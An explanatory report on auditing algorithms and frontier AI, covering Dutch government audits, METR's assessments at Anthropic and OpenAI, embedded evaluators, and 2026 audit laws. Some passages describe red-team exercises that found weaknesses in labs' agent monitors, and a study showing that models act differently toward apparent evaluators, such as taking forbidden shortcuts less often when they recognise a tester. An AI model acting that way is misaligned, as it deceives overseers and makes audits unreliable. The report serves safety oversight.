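The police stopped using CAS in December 2025, three and a half years after the audit. In March 2026 a later justice minister told parliament that the system's exact practical value had been unclear and that it no longer met current standards. Fixing it would have taken more effort than it was worth, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026). The minister credited the decision to the police's own programme for reviewing algorithms, so the Court's audit may have contributed but was not clearly the cause.

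### How the government responded

After the audit, the state secretary for digitalisation asked the ministries whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms that had failed. Chief information officers and privacy or security officers reviewed them, and all six stayed in use. The independent audit thus led to internal reviews, mostly by people in the organisations concerned or their ministries. These officers were well placed to judge security and privacy, but judging bias also takes statistical skills.

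There were sensible reasons not to switch off every algorithm. The Enterprise Agency said that businesses hit by the pandemic would lose support or wait much longer for it. The Court itself warned that stopping an algorithm can mean more manual work and less warning of misuse. Some organisations also fixed problems. The passport office, for example, completed a privacy assessment and set requirements for its supplier.

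The Social Insurance Bank objected that the framework was mainly meant for self-learning systems, whereas its algorithm followed simple rules. The Court replied to such objections that it had based its requirements on existing laws and standards. The Court's check on who can change the code matters just as much for a simple algorithm, because one unauthorised change could affect thousands of pensions.

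### The 2024 survey of AI

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit next asked 70 government organisations about their use of AI. They reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, of which 167 were still experiments. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and only 5%, or about 22, were in the public register. Not every system has to be registered, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*.

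The Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, because the EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on high-risk systems. The organisations reported these figures themselves, and the Court did not audit all 433 systems.

### Follow-up audits in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) audited three models that select people or businesses for closer attention. The benefits agency UWV uses one of them to find people who may have lost their jobs through their own fault, which would disqualify them from unemployment benefit. The Court's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek ministerie van SZW* reports that, of the 55 risks the auditors examined, UWV handled most well.

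UWV takes 70% of the files it investigates from the model and picks the other 30% at random. Investigators don't know how each file was selected. They found people at fault in 17% of the files the model selected and 5.5% of the random ones.

The random sample lets UWV check whether the model does better than chance. If UWV investigated only people the model flagged, it would have nothing to compare the results with. The comparison shows that the model is useful, but 83% of the files it selects turn out not to involve fault.

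The auditors still found that someone could have changed the algorithm without authorisation or without anyone noticing, and that UWV did not actively tell people how it used their data. UWV tested for indirect discrimination by age and sex but not by race or nationality, although it had started a pilot to find out how to do so.

In 2026 the Court audited another police system, iTrechter, which searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for signs of crime. Police staff write profiles of suspicious behaviour, and officers decide which matches to follow up. A public prosecutor must approve each profile, and profiles expire within a year. The police at least partly controlled most of the 48 risks, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*.

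But four years after the CAS audit, the police still lacked some of the same basic checks. They had again done no privacy impact assessment, even though the law required one for iTrechter. The Court told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that the police had no measures against indirect discrimination. For about half of the profiles examined, they had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data. They also did not record what happened after each match, so nobody could calculate how often iTrechter led to a useful result.

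### Audits in other countries

*Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in an international journal for government auditors, notes that national auditors had few guidelines for auditing algorithms. To help fill this gap, the audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a joint guide in 2020, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, which they have since updated. The guide focuses on models that learn from data, while most of the nine algorithms in the Dutch audit followed fixed rules. It also covers technical tests, such as rerunning a model to see whether auditors can reproduce its results.

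There seems to be no reliable count of comparable audits in other countries, and any total would depend on which audits were included. Sweden's national auditor examined automated decisions at three agencies in 2020. In 2024, the UK's National Audit Office published a survey of government bodies' use of AI, but a survey is much less thorough than an audit of particular systems.

### What a national auditor can miss

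National auditors mainly examine public bodies, so they leave most private uses of AI unchecked. They also examine few systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit audited nine algorithms in 2022 and three in 2025, while the organisations in its 2024 survey reported 433 AI systems. The 2022 audit covered only algorithms already in use, so the Court could not catch faults before they affected people.

A separate investigation shows how much harm an algorithm can cause before an outside check. The Dutch probation service uses an algorithm in about 44,000 cases a year to help assess whether people will reoffend, and judges use the resulting reports when deciding on sentences and early release (DutchNews.nl, 2026). In February 2026 the justice inspectorate, part of the justice ministry, announced that someone had swapped formulas in one of the service's algorithms, so it had never predicted risk correctly.

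The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid calculated in *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) that the error had led to a wrong risk assessment in about a quarter of cases. An auditor who relied on documents and interviews might have learned only that nobody had checked the formulas.

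## Outside assessors at frontier AI companies

The Netherlands Court of Audit can examine an agency's algorithm without the agency's consent. Outside assessors at frontier AI developers have mostly worked by invitation, so the company decides whom to let in and how much to show them. The best-documented assessor is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems.

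METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. These companies also give it access to models and free tokens, the units of text they charge for. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*, so it has little need for fees from the companies it assesses. Its reviews are not independent audits in the strict sense, because a company can refuse access and limit what METR publishes. The press still often calls METR independent, as in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

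### Short tests before release

In June 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks, to find the limit of the model's abilities (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had tested had solved, and the tasks were not hard enough to show the model's limit. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

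METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, released in September, mainly using information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

A test like this can reveal a large jump in ability before the public gets a model. It becomes less useful as models solve the hardest available tasks, and it provides little information about how the company controls the model.

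### Reviews of a company's own evidence

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which make a case for how dangerous its models are. An outside reviewer can check whether the evidence supports that case. The first such review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that had too few respondents and too coarse a choice of answers, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR said it would probably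 have rejected the conclusion from the report alone, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported the conclusion.

METR wrote a second review to cover Anthropic's planned changes to the public report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report still relied heavily on non-public evidence. Testing a model would not have exposed the miscounted answer, but a reviewer who checks only the company's argument can miss evidence that the company never mentions.

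The access and the terms have varied a great deal, even at one company in one autumn:

| METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | Benchmark scores, questionnaire, one interview, 10 business days of access | Could edit it, with METR's approval of the final version |
| Review of the risk report's section on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could redact any part or veto publication |
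| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

Anthropic did not use its veto or its right to redact in the October review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they made minor changes after hearing from the company but changed no conclusions.

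### Eleven weeks of research at Anthropic

In its most ambitious assessment, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This matters because models that help to build better models could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, or a little over half a year's work for one person. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

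The staff studied internal records on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed them forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

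acceleration = recent growth per year ÷ earlier growth per year

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For example, if the index used to rise by 10 points a year, it would now rise by 19, with an interval of 15 to 28.

Different choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

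METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace without AI would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also found that AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

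Inside access changed the estimate. Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, points out that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who knew only the public models could argue that one of them was an unusual leap and that the underlying pace had not changed.

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check most of what persuaded METR. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

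METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table describing the missing evidence in general terms, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks could determine whether the acceleration continues.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a rival that learned which research methods were working could copy them, and anyone who wants AI development to slow down has reason to prevent that. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. METR also says the evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so another expert with the same documents might have reached a different figure. One remedy would be to show the full version to someone Anthropic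 does not choose. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand it.

Anthropic controlled the scope too. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. Without such a check, a public promise to put more resources into safety would be hard to verify.

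METR also disclosed some pressures on itself. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### How the August risk report understated the acceleration

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had said about this subject in its August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR had also read the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that that version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

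Brinsa writes that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one leading indicator in the private version. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as roughly two than as less than two. The public wording was accurate, but "not yet" suggested that a doubling was some way off. Only a reviewer with both versions could have noticed that the company considered it plausible that the doubling had already happened.

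METR's November estimate of about two and the figure in Anthropic's August report measure different things, so the estimate alone does not show that the report was wrong. In August, Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what the pace would be without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains. In November, METR compared the pace of progress with that of an earlier period, and some of the increase had causes other than AI. The figure of 1.97 is stronger evidence that the report understated the acceleration, because METR derived it from the report's private version.

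METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who read her colleagues' acceleration study, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

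To Anthropic's credit, it allowed METR to publish all this. But the main finding was not especially awkward for the company, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been warning since September that AI was helping to build its own successors. METR's criticisms of the February and August reports are better evidence that it can publish something unwelcome, though they did not threaten a product launch.

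### Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and proposed that every frontier developer host a permanent team of outside evaluators who could verify a slowdown. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

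The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

The main argument for embedding auditors is that documents are not enough. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," Chiodo said. An engineer can explain which documents matter and describe decisions the team never wrote down.

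The other advantage of embedded evaluators is continuity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that they can watch models take shape in training and follow the decisions about how to build and release them. A team that arrives ten days before a launch can do neither, and it has no earlier observations to compare with the company's account.

### Social ties and control over redaction

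Chiodo nevertheless thinks the proposal is naive, because evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise people who have become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet accountants' standards of independence.

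Auditors can reduce this problem without giving up access to people. They could rotate staff and have colleagues who never enter the building review the conclusions. METR did something similar for the employee with the job offer. The drawback of rotation is that each newcomer has to learn how the company works.

Redaction is harder to solve. Chiodo said that a company whose first proposal reserves the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects political and commercial considerations to decide what a company redacts. The November assessment partly supports this. Anthropic left the conclusion in but removed much of the support for it, at least partly for competitive reasons. The word "proprietary" could also cover most of what an evaluator learns about how a company trains its models.

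The comparison with bank supervisors leaves out their legal powers. METR, as Gyges points out, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges's conclusion that METR is no meaningful check at all is too strong, since METR found real faults in two risk reports and made them public. But when Anthropic cancelled the check on computing power, METR could only report the cancellation.

### Embedded evaluation since September

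Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Accenture's staff will attack models to find weaknesses, test safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, which makes it a contracted review. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better but that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has a commercial relationship to protect in addition to its fee.

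This is in tension with the standard Anthropic set a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The announcement, published on 15 October, also said that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can still require certain redactions. The company is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

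Losing the veto improves on the terms of the October review, but evaluators' access has grown faster than the standards for their work. Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) identifies a more basic problem: companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could verify or disprove. An evaluator can check whether a company kept a promise to run a certain test before every release, but a claim such as "Our models are unlikely to escape human control" is much harder to check because researchers have no settled method for measuring that risk.

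### Models that recognise the tester

Even an evaluator with full access might see unusual behaviour from the model. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study of models' ability to work out whom they are talking to. They note that programming tools such as Claude Code put the user's email address into the text the model reads. Models can also identify some authors from their writing style.

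The researchers gave models the same tasks and changed only the apparent identity of the user. When the user seemed to be a well-known AI researcher or to belong to certain AI organisations, some models reported less confidence in their own behaviour, reasoned more often, and were less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects varied by model and by the person named, and Krywko reports that they were small on average.

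A small difference in how a model behaves with evaluators can change the result of an audit. Suppose a company promises that a model will take a forbidden shortcut in no more than 2.5% of tasks, but the model does so in 3% of tasks for ordinary users and 2% for people it identifies as evaluators. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks would expect to see 20 shortcuts and pass the model, though ordinary users would expect to see 30 in the same number of tasks. A test can also exaggerate the danger. A model that treats a famous safety researcher as trustworthy might help them with a dangerous request that it would refuse from a stranger.

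Embedded evaluators are especially exposed to this problem if they use company accounts, because the model may identify them as the developer's staff. They can remove email addresses and run each test under several identities, including ordinary ones, but disguising their writing style is harder. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but that newer models' reasoning no longer does.

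Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behavior when it has no sign that it is being watched. Steinhardt objects that studying random conversations "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Sampling real use complements deliberate testing. It can show whether test results hold for the public, while deliberate tests can look for rare dangers that no user has yet encountered.

### Matching the development team role for role

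Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs the same range of expertise as the team it audits. If the development team has a role that the audit team lacks, "then that role can't be audited". Suppose nobody on an audit team has trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The auditors could confirm that the company had completed its checklist for this kind of training, but they might not notice that the rewards encouraged the model to hide its mistakes.

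This standard is stricter than some audits need, because one specialist can do a lot with a narrow target. In March 2026, according to METR, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and found several new weaknesses. Chiodo's argument is stronger for claims about the whole company, such as a claim that it has slowed down. To verify that, auditors would need people who understand computing clusters, training methods, security and management decisions. A team of two and a half people, or even six, can't cover all of these in depth at a company that trains frontier models.

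### Practice at OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI has allowed similar reviews, and in autumn 2026 the company and Anthropic were both expanding their work with outside evaluators. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports that doubts persist about the science and the evaluators' independence.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The redactions to the GPT-5 evaluation were much lighter than those at Anthropic in November, although the information METR requested was also less sensitive. Sato, a METR employee, lists the redacted material as details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. None of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. METR also recommended changes to OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, its openly available model, and in October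 2025 published an account of how the company followed up.

Google and Meta took part in a joint pilot with Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents working inside the four companies might act against their developers' wishes. Examining several companies over the same four weeks makes comparison easier than separate agreements would. METR says the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR's list of publications includes no separate review of a Google or Meta model, but the list is incomplete, and other evaluators may have tested the two companies' models.

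In October 2026 METR published the results of another three-week exercise, this time at OpenAI. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tried to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use. According to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified the fixes.

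## The 2026 laws and pledges on auditing frontier AI

No US law yet requires a frontier developer to undergo an outside audit, so assessors such as METR still depend on invitations. Illinois will start requiring audits in 2028. California has passed two laws about the auditors themselves, Virginia has ordered a study, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Most of the important dates are still to come:

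| Date | What happens | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Already in force | Under California's SB 53, large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Yes |
| 31 December 2026 | Six companies form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls | No |
| 1 January 2027 | The Illinois law takes effect, and large developers must file a disclosure statement | Yes |
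| 31 January 2027 | The six companies have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee review | No |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois audits begin, and California must have criteria for verification organisations | Yes |
| 1 January 2029 | California bans unregistered auditors from checking compliance with state law | Yes |

### California's disclosure law

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches, but the public has no right to see the incident reports.

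*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules could lock in bad policies, but waiting could expose people to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies are supposed to verify the companies' claims, and later rules can draw on what they learn. Some of the report's writers and advisers have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports, so they know the field well but are not detached from it.

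Verification is the weaker part of this arrangement, because state officials receive documents but no outsider has to compare them with what happens inside the company. METR could spot the understatement in Anthropic's August risk report only because it had also read the private version. The Carnegie report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

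### Illinois's annual audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, became law in July 2026. It borrows many of its main duties from California's law and a similar one in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement is new, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes it as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to outside verification.

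The audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model and report incidents, but they don't need an audit. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 for companies already above both thresholds. Others have 90 days after they first qualify.

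The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. An audit under the Illinois law therefore won't cover a biased hiring tool or an inaccurate sepsis model.

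**What the auditor checks.** The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act and assesses its internal controls. Section 10 covers the company's safety framework, the transparency report for each new model, and a ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general. But the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, so it is unclear whether the auditor must check that the company reported every incident.

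The company writes many of the criteria. Its framework must address ten topics, such as how it tests for dangerous abilities and protects model weights, but the company decides what tests to run and what results to accept. Suppose one company promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, while another promises to test only models it considers much more capable than the last. If both release a slightly better model without testing it, only the first has broken its framework.

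This gives companies a reason to promise less. But the framework is public, so outsiders can criticise a weak one. A company that makes a material change to its framework must also publish its justification within 30 days.

**Who the auditor is.** The company chooses and pays the auditor, so this is a contracted audit, although the Act calls it independent. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety. The audit report must list the participants and disclose their conflicts of interest.

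These rules are looser than the EU's rules for platform audits. Illinois does not limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor or expressly bar the auditor from selling the company other services. The Act also does not define "financial interest". Owning shares would surely count, but it is less clear whether an ordinary commercial relationship, such as Accenture's heavy use of Anthropic's programming tool, would.

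The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. An auditor could compare the public and unredacted versions, as METR did. The company may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct tests of models, so auditors may have to negotiate for both.

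Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

Even the state may not see the full report. Its emergency management agency and attorney general can ask for access, but the Act allows the company to make the same redactions for them. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. The Act does not specify how they could if a company objected.

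The attorney general can sue a company that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that needs an audit. The audit may therefore influence companies more through publicity, or by giving the attorney general evidence for several violations, than through a single fine.

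Employees can also provide information between audits. The Act protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report serious dangers or violations to the state, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

### California's two laws on auditors

In September 2026 California adopted two laws that regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. SB 813 creates an official status for "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations apply, what qualifies them, and when they lose the status (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

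The agency must set up working groups to help identify standards. These must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. The agency can also consult universities, trade unions and consumer groups, but the law does not guarantee them a place in the groups.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, with a minimum level based on state law and a higher one based on best practice, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law has no commission. It requires criteria for choosing verification organisations, but each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Unless the agency requires common methods, two recognised organisations could test the same model in different ways and reach different conclusions.

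SB 813 gives companies one reason to pay for an audit voluntarily. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the system was audited to a recognised standard, although the audit does not settle the case.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law unless they have registered. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes rules on independence that are more detailed than those in Illinois:

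- Auditors may not check their own work, such as a control they designed for the company.
- They may not have a business relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although they can accept reasonable pay for the audit.
- Nobody may negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it.
- People who had material responsibility for the audited matter as company employees must wait 12 months before auditing it.

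An audit team must also collectively have all the necessary skills, a weaker requirement than Chiodo's that auditors match the development team role for role. The audit report must describe any important gaps in access and anything within its scope that the auditor could not assess. These disclosures would help a reader tell a thorough audit from a shallow one, but the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require publication.

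To join the registry, auditors only have to pay a fee and supply information about their business, qualifications and methods. The state does not have to test their competence first, and it must announce that registration is not an endorsement. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* therefore uses too strong a word when it describes the two laws as creating a state "licensing" process. The Coalition is a campaign group that testified for the California measures.

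The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's independence rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

The registry also covers only audits for compliance with state law, so AB 1405's rules on independence would not apply to a review that a company arranges just to meet its White House pledge.

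### Virginia's study

Virginia considered licensing verification organisations but postponed the decision. The version of HB 797 introduced in January 2026 would have let these organisations apply for a state licence and created an advisory board to help oversee them, according to a summary by VPAP (2026).

The final version, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), only orders a study. The commission had until 1 November 2026 to report on whether the state should develop a framework for these organisations. It had to consider the risks of AI systems in use in Virginia, whether anyone can measure those risks, what standards already exist, and what a framework would cost. It had to study licensing only if it recommended a framework.

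This order makes sense because a licence has little value if nobody can say what its holder should measure. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027, but HB 797 does not commit them to one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

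1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company responds.

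The first two layers resemble the separation between builders and checkers in the three lines model. The fourth layer lets auditors bypass the executives responsible for a launch, which fairness reviewers at many lenders cannot do.

But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

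The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published dates that the companies had agreed with its AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

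There is no date for finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract in December, even if the first report came a year later, or never. The deadlines still make some failures easier to notice, because from January journalists and members of Congress can ask each company who its auditor is.

The dates could also cause trouble, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor hired early can point out that a draft standard is too vague to check. But an auditor that helps write the standard or design the controls may later have to judge its own work, which AB 1405 will forbid in audits for compliance with California law.

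### The federal FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to submit their language models to independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill was before Congress in mid-September 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

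Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the audit requirement at a meeting with lawmakers in September. OpenAI had supported state AI laws before, but this was the first time it had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. It supports only parts of the bill.

If a federal rule required audits, companies might not need a separate one for Illinois. The state will let a company comply with its law by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document, if the state decides that the federal rules on audits and incident reports are at least substantially equivalent. The White House accord probably would not qualify, because the federal document must require audits and set standards for reporting incidents.

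Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. The administration has encouraged companies to promise external audits while opposing the kind of state law that requires them.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, focuses more on testing the models themselves. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose "systemic risks", such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These evaluations supplement the company's own tests.

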